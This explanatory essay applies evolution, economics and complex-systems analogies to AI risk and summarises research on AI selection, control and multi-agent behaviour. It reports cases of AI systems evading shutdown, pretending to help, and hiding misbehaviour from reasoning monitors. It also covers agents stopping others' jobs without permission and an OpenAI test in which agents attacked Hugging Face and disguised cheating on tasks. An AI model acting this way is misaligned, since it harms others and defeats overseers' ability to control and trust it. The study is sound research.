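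According to the technology site Stuff, they expect breeder-like control to make catastrophe less likely, although a system could still escape. Without that control, AI systems that copied themselves efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* adds that this competition for energy, computing power and data could begin long before AI matches people at every task.

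AI could also evolve much faster than animals do. It could pass on what it had learned and improve by design, according to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. A language model might predict which functions it needs to survive, then find and add the code for them. Bacteria do something similar when they acquire genes from other bacteria.

Boudry and Friederich think that this kind of exchange weakens natural selection, because it mixes the features of different lineages (groups of systems descended from a common model). But mixing may not make the systems safer. Bacteria often become resistant to antibiotics by exchanging genes, and code that helps an AI avoid shutdown could spread between unrelated systems in the same way.

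Müller and colleagues recommend that the reproduction of AI systems stay under complete and centralized human control. *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, a post by the blogger prior probability, contrasts their warning with a reply that Boudry published in PNAS in July, subtitled "not yet a Darwinian threat". The two positions are fairly close, since both hold that the danger depends on who controls reproduction. Current AI doesn't fit either scenario perfectly, because people still do the copying, but anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and no central authority decides what they copy.

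Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions in evolution in 1995. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) puts their number at seven or eight in nearly 4 billion years. Müller and colleagues fear another, in which AI replaces or dominates humans. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think a different transition is possible, in which people and AI systems eventually merge into one "evolutionary individual", as two microbes did when they formed the first complex cell, the type that makes up animals and plants. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes this idea as still speculative.

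One reason to doubt the comparison with merged microbes is that those microbes reproduce together. One of them became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy, and cells pass it on when they divide, so if the cell does badly, the mitochondrion does too. By contrast, a company can copy an AI model without copying its users, and people don't pass a model on to their children biologically. A merger also might not be good for humans, since mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own.

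### When all copies face the same test

In November 2026, the MIT economist Andrew Lo and his co-authors published two mathematical models of selection among AI systems. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a lineage of identical agents that sometimes have to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send someone a confidential document. In each generation, the environment rewards only one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that chose the rewarded action produces *m* new copies, and the others produce none.

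Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and conduct in 20 percent. A copy that always does the task is most likely to be rewarded. But if every copy always does the task, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which is in the fifth generation on average.

If a share *f* of the copies does the task, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* in a task generation and *m*(1 − *f*) in a conduct generation. Its average logarithmic growth is

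ln *m* + 0.8 ln *f* + 0.2 ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when 0.8/*f* = 0.2/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage therefore does the task as often as the environment rewards it. The table shows how a lineage that starts at size 1 changes in size over ten generations if *m* is 2 and two of those generations reward conduct.

| Share of copies doing the task | Chance that a copy earns a reward | Size after ten generations | Log growth lost per generation |
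|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 | Infinite |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.19 |

The 80/20 lineage wins even though each of its copies earns a reward only 68 percent of the time. A gambler faces the same problem, because betting everything on the favorite in every race soon leaves nothing to bet, even though the favorite usually wins.

The result depends on the copies sharing a risk. A scandal that leads a company to withdraw a model affects every copy, while one customer's complaint may affect only one. If each copy faced an independent test, always doing the task would be best. If all copies faced the same test in half of the generations, the best rate would be 88 percent.

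The copies also have to choose independently of each other. If they all made the same choice in each generation, a lineage that chose the task 80 percent of the time would die out the first time it chose wrongly. Copies of one model may well choose alike. The model Jev, for instance, gave the same wrong answer to an edited puzzle 500 times out of 500. The all-or-nothing rewards matter too, because if copies that choose wrongly can still reproduce a little, always taking one action may be best.

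In the model, selection favors good conduct only when people reward it. A test environment that rewards only finished tasks favors agents that always do the task, and these agents die out once they meet people who sometimes reward conduct. Brennan and colleagues also study agents that learn from experience which action people reward. After 100 experiences in which only conduct is rewarded, reversing such an agent's preference takes another 100 in which only the task is rewarded. But the agent will probably break the rule at least once within the first 12 of these.

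Brennan and colleagues tested parts of this theory on small neural networks. A network that learned to predict which action would earn a reward, and kept training on its whole history, came close to matching the true frequencies. Networks trained by reinforcement learning instead moved toward always taking whichever action earned a reward more often. AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so a mixture of behaviors might have to come from selection among models after training. But companies often correct a model that fails and release it again instead of ending its lineage. No experiment has yet tested the theory on language models, though Brennan and colleagues propose one.

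### When selection favors helping humans

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when selection would favor AI systems that give up some of their own growth to help people. In the model, an AI lineage grows by using its resources to make more copies. A copy can instead use part of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as public health. This may make people richer and healthier, but that alone doesn't cause selection to favor helping, because lineages that don't help benefit just as much from people's greater wealth and health.

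Helping can pay if people treat helpful systems better. Lo and Zhao assume that a shock, such as a power failure or a flaw in shared software, occasionally hits every copy in a lineage. People then restore some of the copies and try to choose the ones that helped. Helping works like insurance, because it costs something in normal times and protects the lineage after a shock. If people do nothing else to reward helpful systems, selection favors a lineage in which the share of copies that help is

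*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. Here *p* is the chance of a shock in each generation, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they choose. The lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it, is *a*.

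The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage loses by paying for protection that unhelpful copies sometimes get free, and the third reflects its ability to recover without people. With a 2 percent chance of a shock and a 10 percent cost of helping, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of human choices | Self-restoration relative to human restoration | Share of copies that help |
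|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

Even in the best case, only a fifth of the copies help. Selection stops favoring help if people choose with less than about 86 percent accuracy, or if the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it. A smaller loss of accuracy combined with a weaker ability to self-restore can have the same effect.

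The results are much better if people also reward helpful systems in normal times. With 90 percent accuracy, an extra reward worth 12.5 percent of a copy's normal resources is enough for selection to favor lineages in which every copy helps. These rewards may matter more than rescue after disasters, since customers pay for useful AI every day. But they mostly pay for help with their own goals, which may not benefit other people.

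### How the incentive to help can erode

A lineage could become less dependent on people by building its own recovery systems. Once these systems protect it using fewer resources than helping people does, selection favors putting resources only into recovery systems, and helping stops abruptly. The incentive to help can also disappear without new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy gets less human help as the AI population grows, so lineages that can grow without people eventually have no reason to help them.

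Accurate choices also depend on people being willing to check which AI systems deserve support, which takes effort and may benefit everyone, including those who don't check. In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit being careful or careless, and careful people die out if everyone benefits equally. This is the least realistic part of the model, because companies and governments make most such decisions and can change their policies far faster than human populations evolve. But they have a similar problem, since each would benefit if others did the checking.

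Selection may also favor some help for humans, but too little for them to survive. If AI systems can recover well enough on their own, a declining human population has less to offer them, which further weakens their incentive to help. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that differed only in when shocks occurred. In 52 percent of them, helping became common enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In the model, AI systems that depend entirely on people for recovery can't drive humans to extinction, because their own population collapses first.

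Lo and Zhao did not fit the model to data on deployed systems, and they describe its thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts." Nobody knows how often shocks will hit whole lineages, or how well people can recognize systems that truly help. Lo and Zhao also assume that unhelpful AI reduces human population growth.

People could control AI more directly by limiting the copies of systems they judge to be unhelpful. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help by 15 percent, and escaping human control by 20 percent. People misjudge 10 percent of the systems that don't pretend or escape. Helping is then the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's copies. If the penalty is weaker, systems grow faster by ignoring people. Because people sometimes penalize helpful systems by mistake, a stronger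 penalty makes pretending the better strategy.

The upper limit relies on the assumption that pretenders always fool the evaluators. If people caught some of them, stronger penalties would make pretending less attractive too. There is some evidence that penalties can encourage concealment, though it comes from training, not from competition between deployed systems. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized models for misbehavior visible in the models' reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of stopping it.

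Successful control may have only a temporary effect. Suppose people stop limiting unhelpful systems and no longer distinguish them from helpful ones. Suppose also that a fully helpful lineage leaves 5 percent fewer successors per generation than a self-directed one, that shocks are rare, and that 50 generations of AI pass in one human generation. After one human generation, the helpful lineage will have shrunk to about 8 percent of its former size relative to the self-directed one.

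## Economies, ecosystems and organizations as complex adaptive systems

Lo and Zhao's models contain only a few kinds of agents, and most of them follow fixed rules. A real economy contains millions of people and companies that keep adapting to one another. Steinhardt thought such systems might be the most useful reference class for future machine learning. In 2023 he drew a warning from them, arguing that they are hard to control and often develop goals that nobody chose.

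### Complex and complicated systems

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that adjust to each other and to their surroundings. If a city closes a bridge, drivers change their routes, shops near the bridge lose customers, and some residents eventually move away. Nobody could discover these effects by testing one driver at a time. A complicated system also has many parts, but each part does much the same thing whatever the others do. An airliner has millions of parts, yet engineers can test an engine on the ground and have a good idea of how it will behave on the wing.

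Some complex systems, such as hurricanes, organize themselves but don't adapt by learning from their surroundings. *Large Language Models and Emergence* distinguishes these from adaptive systems by where their order comes from. In physics and chemistry, order comes from many simple parts following simple rules. Brains, economies and language models extract it from complicated surroundings, which for a language model means an enormous amount of text.

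Steinhardt argues that complex systems are hard to control because of emergence and feedback. People can't trace an emergent failure to a single part or easily predict what the system will do as it grows. Feedback means that the parts respond to any intervention, and each response changes the situation for the others. When a government limits pollution, for example, some companies buy cleaner equipment and others move abroad. Many complex systems also have several parts that do the same job, so when one is shut down, others may take over, as when traffic from a closed street moves to the next one.

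Steinhardt adds that a whole system can act as if it had a goal. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people grew less careful when cases fell and more careful when cases rose. This kept the number of people each patient infected close to 1, as if society were aiming for that value, and many policies had surprisingly little effect. He names self-preservation and growth as two common emergent goals.

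Organizations provide some evidence about self-preservation. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) found that 148 of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 still existed fifty years later. Companies don't last as long. *The Mortality of Companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) found that about half of the companies listed on North American stock markets disappear within roughly ten years, often through mergers. Shareholders can profit when their company ceases to exist, but an agency's staff usually can't profit from its closure. This suggests that organizations tend to preserve themselves when their members want them to, so their self-preservation is easier to explain than an ant colony's.

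### Roads, toads and share prices

One of Steinhardt's examples is a city that builds highways to relieve congestion and ends up with more congestion. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) uses data from 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 to measure how much driving on interstate highways rises when their total lane length grows by 1 percent.

A simple comparison of cities could mislead, because planners may build roads where they expect traffic, or to help cities in decline. Duranton and Turner therefore looked at differences in road building that they could predict from explorers' routes of 1835 to 1850, railroads of 1898 and a highway plan of 1947. The people who chose these routes could not have known how much people would want to drive in the 1980s. Their preferred estimate was 1.03 percent more driving for each 1 percent of extra road, with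 a standard error of 0.11. Driving therefore grows roughly in proportion to the amount of road, and congestion stays about the same. The estimate is too close to 1 to support Steinhardt's claim that congestion gets worse.

The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, from trucks and from people who moved to the area, and surprisingly little came from other roads. But new highways explain only a small part of the growth in traffic over those twenty years. Interstate lanes in the average area increased by about 12 percent, while driving on them roughly doubled.

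Drivers thwarted the planners in this case, but so predictably that one number describes how millions of them respond. *Large Language Models and Emergence* makes the general point that simple descriptions like this one provide "levers for control and design". A planner who knows that new lanes will fill up can try something else. *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter* (García López, Pasidis and Viladecans Marsal, 2022) finds the same general pattern in the 545 largest European cities. However, new roads attracted considerably less extra traffic in cities that charged drivers, and congestion fell where public transport expanded. *Highway traffic in Britain* (Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner, 2024) shows with a theoretical model that extra traffic need not cause congestion if population and employment change little.

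Attempts to control one species with another have had more varied results. In 1935 Australian scientists imported about 100 cane toads and released their offspring to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them. By common estimates, Australia now has more than 200 million cane toads.

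Ten years earlier, Australia had begun one of the most successful pest control projects in history. Prickly pear cactus had overrun about 24 million hectares. Scientists imported about 3,000 eggs of an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat the cactus, bred the moths and released them widely. By 1933 the caterpillars had destroyed most of the cactus. The scientists had checked before the release that the caterpillars would not eat crops, and Australia has no native cacti. The moth's effects were easier to predict than the toads' because the moth interacted with so few other species, while the toads eat almost anything that fits in their mouths. The moth later reached Florida, where it attacked native cacti.

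Most such projects neither succeed nor cause serious harm. Cock and colleagues counted more than 6,000 introductions of insects to control other insects up to 2010. The new insect established itself in about a third of these introductions and controlled the pest satisfactorily in about a tenth. These figures don't include harm to other species, which scientists often didn't look for.

Financial markets can go wrong much faster. On May 6, 2010, an investor's program began to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US regulators' report, the program was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more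 than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

At its lowest point, the Dow Jones share index was down about 9 percent for the day, and more than half of that loss had occurred within minutes. Each trading program did roughly what its owner designed it to do, so testing any one of them alone would probably not have revealed the danger. An automatic five-second pause in trading on the futures exchange was enough to stop the crash. Prices then began to recover, and most of the sudden loss was gone within about 20 minutes.

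### Control through repeated attempts

Regulators responded to the crash by introducing automatic pauses for individual shares. On August 24, 2015, there were nearly 1,300 of these pauses, which made it harder to price funds that held the paused shares. The regulators and exchanges then revised the rules. One critic of Steinhardt's essay complained that most of its examples stop after one attempt. Feedback makes a system respond in unexpected ways, but people can also learn from it what to change next time.

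Infectious disease shows that people can control some things they can't predict. Germs evolve, and nobody can fully predict how they will spread. But *How to tame a complex system*, from The Roots of Progress, points out that almost all germs reach people by a few routes, such as food, water, air, insect bites and wounds, and that enough heat or a harsh chemical kills almost all of them. Surgeons can't predict which germs will land on a scalpel, but they know that sterilization will kill them.

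In the United States, infectious diseases killed 797 of every 100,000 people in 1900 and 36 in 1980. The rate then rose to 63 by 1995, largely because of AIDS, and bacteria continue to evolve resistance to antibiotics, so keeping infectious diseases under control takes constant work. Gaining that control also took decades of trial and error, during which millions of people died. Developers can learn about AI by trial and error too, if early failures are visible and recoverable. Steinhardt's warning applies most strongly to failures that are hidden or irreversible.

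### May's condition for stability

Large systems might also be harder to control simply because they have more parts. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May found a condition under which a large ecosystem with random interactions is stable, meaning that it returns to normal after a small disturbance:

σ√(SC) < 1.

*S* is the number of species, and *C* is the chance that any given species directly affects any other. These effects are random with an average of zero, and σ is their standard deviation, which is roughly their typical strength. The 1 on the right is the rate at which each species would return to its normal numbers if the others stayed constant.

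A species feels the effects of about *SC* others. Some raise its numbers and others lower them, so the effects partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only with the square root of *SC*. Disturbances die away if this combined effect is weaker than the species' own tendency to return to normal, and grow if it is stronger.

Suppose *C* is 0.1 and σ is 0.3. With 100 species, the left side is 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95, so the ecosystem is stable. With 200, it is 0.3 × √20 ≈ 1.34, so the ecosystem is unstable. The limit is 111 species, and adding a 112th can make the ecosystem unstable even if that species is similar to the others.

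Rain forests contain far more species than that, and they can persist because their interactions aren't random. More rabbits lead to more foxes, which lead to fewer rabbits, so changes in either population tend to be corrected. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed in 2012 that if every interaction is between a predator and its prey, and the strengths follow a bell curve, the limit rises from 1 to about 2.75. The ecosystem in the earlier example could then have about 840 species. Real species also tend to have a few strong interactions and many weak ones, and species that can't coexist with the rest die out. If an ecosystem fails May's test, its populations may rise and fall in cycles or settle at new levels rather than collapse.

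A similar square root appears in neural networks. Each unit adds up signals from *n* others, and if the weights are random with standard deviation σ, the signals grow or shrink from layer to layer by a factor proportional to σ√*n*. In a deep network, they can soon become too large or too small for learning. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes an experiment in which a network learned when its initial weights had one spread and failed to learn when they had another. Developers solved this problem by choosing a smaller σ for larger *n*. A larger system therefore doesn't have to be unstable if someone can adjust how strongly its parts interact, which ecologists can't do for a forest.

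### Whether a neural network belongs in this class

Drivers and companies have their own aims, and foxes try to eat, but a unit in a neural network only adds up numbers and passes on the result. If complex systems are hard to control because their members pursue their own aims, this difference could undermine the comparison with neural networks.

Stein and Raidl argue that training is a complex system anyway, because it shares three properties with the systems that scientists usually study under that name:

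- It can depend heavily on how it starts. In one set of experiments, changing how the initial weights were drawn changed the error on new examples by up to 12 percent.
- It involves feedback. The gradient determines how each weight changes, and the gradient itself depends on all the other weights.
- It is sensitive to its surroundings, which are the training data. In a 2017 experiment, a change to one training image that was too small to see reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

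They conclude that some of the difficulty of understanding how networks learn may be impossible to remove. This is a good reason to call training complex, but it doesn't show that networks will resist control as economies do. A much simpler system, with one variable and no goals, can be just as sensitive. For example, if we repeatedly replace a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*), a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.53 after ten steps, while a starting value of 0.52 becomes about 0.996.

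Developers also have two advantages over anyone who manages an economy. The first is full access to the system, as Stein and Raidl acknowledge. Developers can record every weight and rerun training from the same starting point with one thing changed, while a central bank cannot rerun a recession. The second is that all the weights change to reduce the same measure of error, whereas companies compete with each other. A network can still exploit a flaw in its reward, much as companies exploit a flaw in a tax law, but it is the network as a whole that adapts to the measure, and its units have no interests of their own.

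Steinhardt had anticipated the objection that neurons aren't agents and gave two replies. One is that agency could arise at an intermediate level, in groups of neurons. He compares this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which part of a person's brain seems to pursue a goal such as cleanliness and to produce reasons for not giving it up. This is speculative. A compulsion can strengthen itself because the brain keeps learning, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed during use. During training, a group of neurons could protect itself only by affecting the model's score or what the model tries next.

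His other reply is more convincing. A deployed model interacts with users who search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, with companies that adapt their business to it, and increasingly with other AI agents. If many people use the same writing assistant, the style it uses most may spread and end up in the training data for the next model. This larger system does contain agents, so the comparison with economies fits deployment much better than training.

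The critic who complained about single attempts also objected that the whole argument is nearly circular. People often call a system complex because they find it hard to understand, so it is unsurprising that such systems are hard to control. Steinhardt can avoid this problem by defining complexity in terms of interacting parts and feedback, then checking separately how well people control the systems that qualify. But the claim that complex systems are hard to control is then only partly true, because road charges, cactus moths and sanitation all worked in systems as adaptive as those where other measures failed.

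Sensitivity can make a system easier to steer, because a small change in the right place has a large effect. In experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, just telling a model that cheating was allowed greatly reduced its misbehavior elsewhere. But it is difficult to find the right place before the system has done serious harm.

### Steinhardt's lessons as predictions

Steinhardt drew several lessons for AI safety from other complex systems. They are advice, but four of them imply predictions that researchers can test.

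| Lesson | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Use good oversight from the start, so that models can't practice on weak overseers | Models trained first with easily fooled graders will deceive better graders more often |
| Build a safe small system before a large one | Good behavior from pretraining will survive later training better than good behavior added afterward |
| Use diverse models | Different models will catch more of each other's mistakes than copies of one model will |
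| Train models to have limited aims | Models that learn to stop at a certain point in some tasks will also stop in unfamiliar ones |

Recent work supports the prediction about pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well reduced the share of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training narrowed the gap between the models but did not close it. A harder test would be reinforcement learning that rewards bad behavior. In the study by Khursheed and colleagues, such training removed most of the benefit of a carefully trained character within 120 steps, but that character came from post-training.

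The prediction about diversity has been less accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

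Different models probably still check each other better than copies do, since copies share nearly all their weaknesses. But buying models from several companies provides less protection than it seems to, and the protection may shrink as models improve. Steinhardt also saw a drawback to diversity. Competition between AI systems with different goals could favor the most selfish ones, as Hendrycks fears.

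### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the comparison with economies to predict how people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to spread ideas. If AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, these systems could keep growing while serving people less and less.

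Each step toward replacing people with AI could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that replaces its accountants with AI saves money, and one that refuses may lose business to rivals. A government may get faster and better decisions by delegating them to AI. The changes can also reinforce each other, because companies with few human workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. Similarly, the AI lineages in Lo and Zhao's model stop helping people once the lineages can recover from disasters alone.

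Workers might not notice at first that their share of the economy is falling. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then raises production to 1,000 units, while the workers' share falls to 6 percent. They still receive 60 units, so they seem no worse off. But everyone else now receives 940 units instead of 40, and workers have to compete with them for land, energy and political influence. If this competition raises the price of housing and food, the workers' 60 units will buy less.

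Automation doesn't necessarily disempower people, because the other 940 units belong to somebody. People own companies, directly or through pension funds, and voters can tax the owners. But many people own very little, and property is only as secure as the government that protects it. Owners might also leave so many decisions to AI that they control their companies in name only.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from oil has less need to keep its citizens productive and content, and many such governments are undemocratic. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's dependence on oil money. However, oil didn't replace Norway's teachers, soldiers and civil servants, so its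 government still needed its people in ways that a government with very capable AI might not.

The theory can be tested before its worst predictions come true. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls provide more than 80 percent of federal revenue, and most of that revenue comes from wages. If wages and the taxes on them shrink as a share of the economy, Kulveit and colleagues would expect governments to become less responsive to ordinary people. If governments stayed just as responsive for many years afterward, the case for a link between needing people and serving them would be much weaker.

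## What groups of AI agents have done

It may take years to find out whether governments neglect workers they no longer need. Groups of AI agents are easier to study, because researchers can run the same team many times. They are also a good test of the three comparisons, since each predicts something different. If agents act like people, they should do less about a problem when others could deal with it. If training has selected them for high scores, they should work hard at whatever they think earns a score and neglect the rest. If a group of agents is a complex system, tests of single agents should be poor predictors of how the group behaves.

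### Bystanders and AI teams

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. One of the other speakers then seemed to have a seizure. All the other voices were recordings, and the students could not find out what anyone else was doing. Of those who thought only they could hear the seizure, 85 percent reported it before the recording ended, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were.

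Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané attribute the students' inaction to diffusion of responsibility. When several people could help, each feels less pressure to act, expects less blame for not acting, and can assume that someone else is already helping. Having more bystanders mainly delays help for the victim. If each of five people has a 31 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent, almost the same as with a lone bystander. But the chance that someone had helped within 45 seconds was about 50 percent with one bystander and zero with five.

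AI agents in teams seem to leave problems to others too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and it cost $4,000 to treat a patient and $500 to discharge one. Catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to either exceed the budget or leave more sepsis patients untreated.

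The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models.

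Another model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams generally did all three less often. After allowing for differences between models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviors, the difference was 4 points, so the behaviors statistically account for 84 percent of the gap. On the news task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, so diffusion of responsibility can't be the whole explanation.

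Srinivasan and colleagues tried a dozen remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for everyone and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it nearly did so for every model except Opus 4.6.

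The human comparison predicts the neglect and suggests why making one agent responsible worked better than making everyone responsible. But selection for high scores predicts much the same neglect. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and each coder had its own part to finish, so a coder that keeps to its part is doing what training rewarded. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because agents in teams worked alongside more agents and also had narrower assignments. A better test would vary the number of other agents while keeping each agent's instructions the same.

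*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Across 22,500 runs, it found that merely telling a model that its peers had agreed on an answer could make it put in less effort. Some models worked out the right answer in their reasoning and then gave the majority's wrong one. Like Darley and Latané's students, the models were responding to peers who weren't there. However, giving in to a majority is different from leaving a job to others, and models could have learned either habit from human text without feeling anything like responsibility.

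The comparison with complex systems correctly predicts that tests of single agents will be a poor guide to how teams behave. Mythos Preview's results suggest that even a team's behavior on one task is a poor guide to its behavior on another. But the comparison with complex systems gives no indication of whether teams will be safer or less safe than single agents.

### One agent for everyone or one each

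All the agents in a sepsis team worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people who need the same resource. Their 77 scenarios cover four settings, in which people share a computing budget, a queue for getting code into a software release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In each scenario, they compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could message each other. The table shows the results for two Claude models in three of the settings.

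| Shared resource | Measure of success | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

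In the fourth setting, one person made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as a team did.

Many agents that shared a computing budget took no action. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66 percent acted in teams of four but only 10 percent in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams averaged fewer active agents (about 1.6, compared with 2.6). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that acted fell from 82 to 25 percent. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so team size may not be the only cause.

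This looks like the bystander effect, in which each person can hope that someone else will help the victim. It is stranger, though, because these agents had jobs to run for their own users, and no other agent was likely to run those jobs. Reasoning from selection for high scores would lead us to expect agents trained to finish tasks to compete for the budget, but these agents did not.

GPT and Qwen agents competed by stopping or shrinking other agents' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually achieved more in runs where agents interfered in this way. The differences between models presumably come from how each company trained them, but nobody could have predicted them from a general idea such as selection for high scores.

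Adding a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first helped a great deal with the computing budget, and teams of four and eight then did better than a single agent. But a lead hardly helped with group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and let only a lead confirm them, 47 percent honored the request, compared with 46 percent in reruns with no change.

The problem with the group orders was mostly timing. The agent that confirmed an order had nearly always received the request but often had not yet read it. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the agents honored the request in 73 percent of the reruns. The comparison with complex systems is the most useful one here, because the failure came from how the agents' actions interacted rather than from any agent's goals. The remedy resembles the automatic pause that stopped the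 2010 share crash.

More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams that couldn't send messages succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for teams that could, although both could read shared patient notes. In scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had every relevant fact for 80 percent of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed, so lack of information often wasn't the problem.

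Missing instructions explain this at least as well as diffusion of responsibility does. When the researchers told every agent to insist on same-day visits, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95 percent of the time. That was more often than the single agent, which did not have those instructions.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board, forming a much larger group that nobody at the company had intended. They were among tens of thousands of agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent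 of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigation had serious limits, which METR describes in detail. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could redact their report. Their scope didn't include how training had produced the behavior or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They couldn't run the research model themselves. Because most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, even though copies of it had joined the attack. They found that its analyses often uncritically reflected the point of view of the agents being studied. The transcripts also came from agents that used the message board, so the researchers couldn't use them to determine how a typical agent in the test behaved.

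Many agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject the answers. No such grader existed, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scoring worked and to make their cheating look legitimate.

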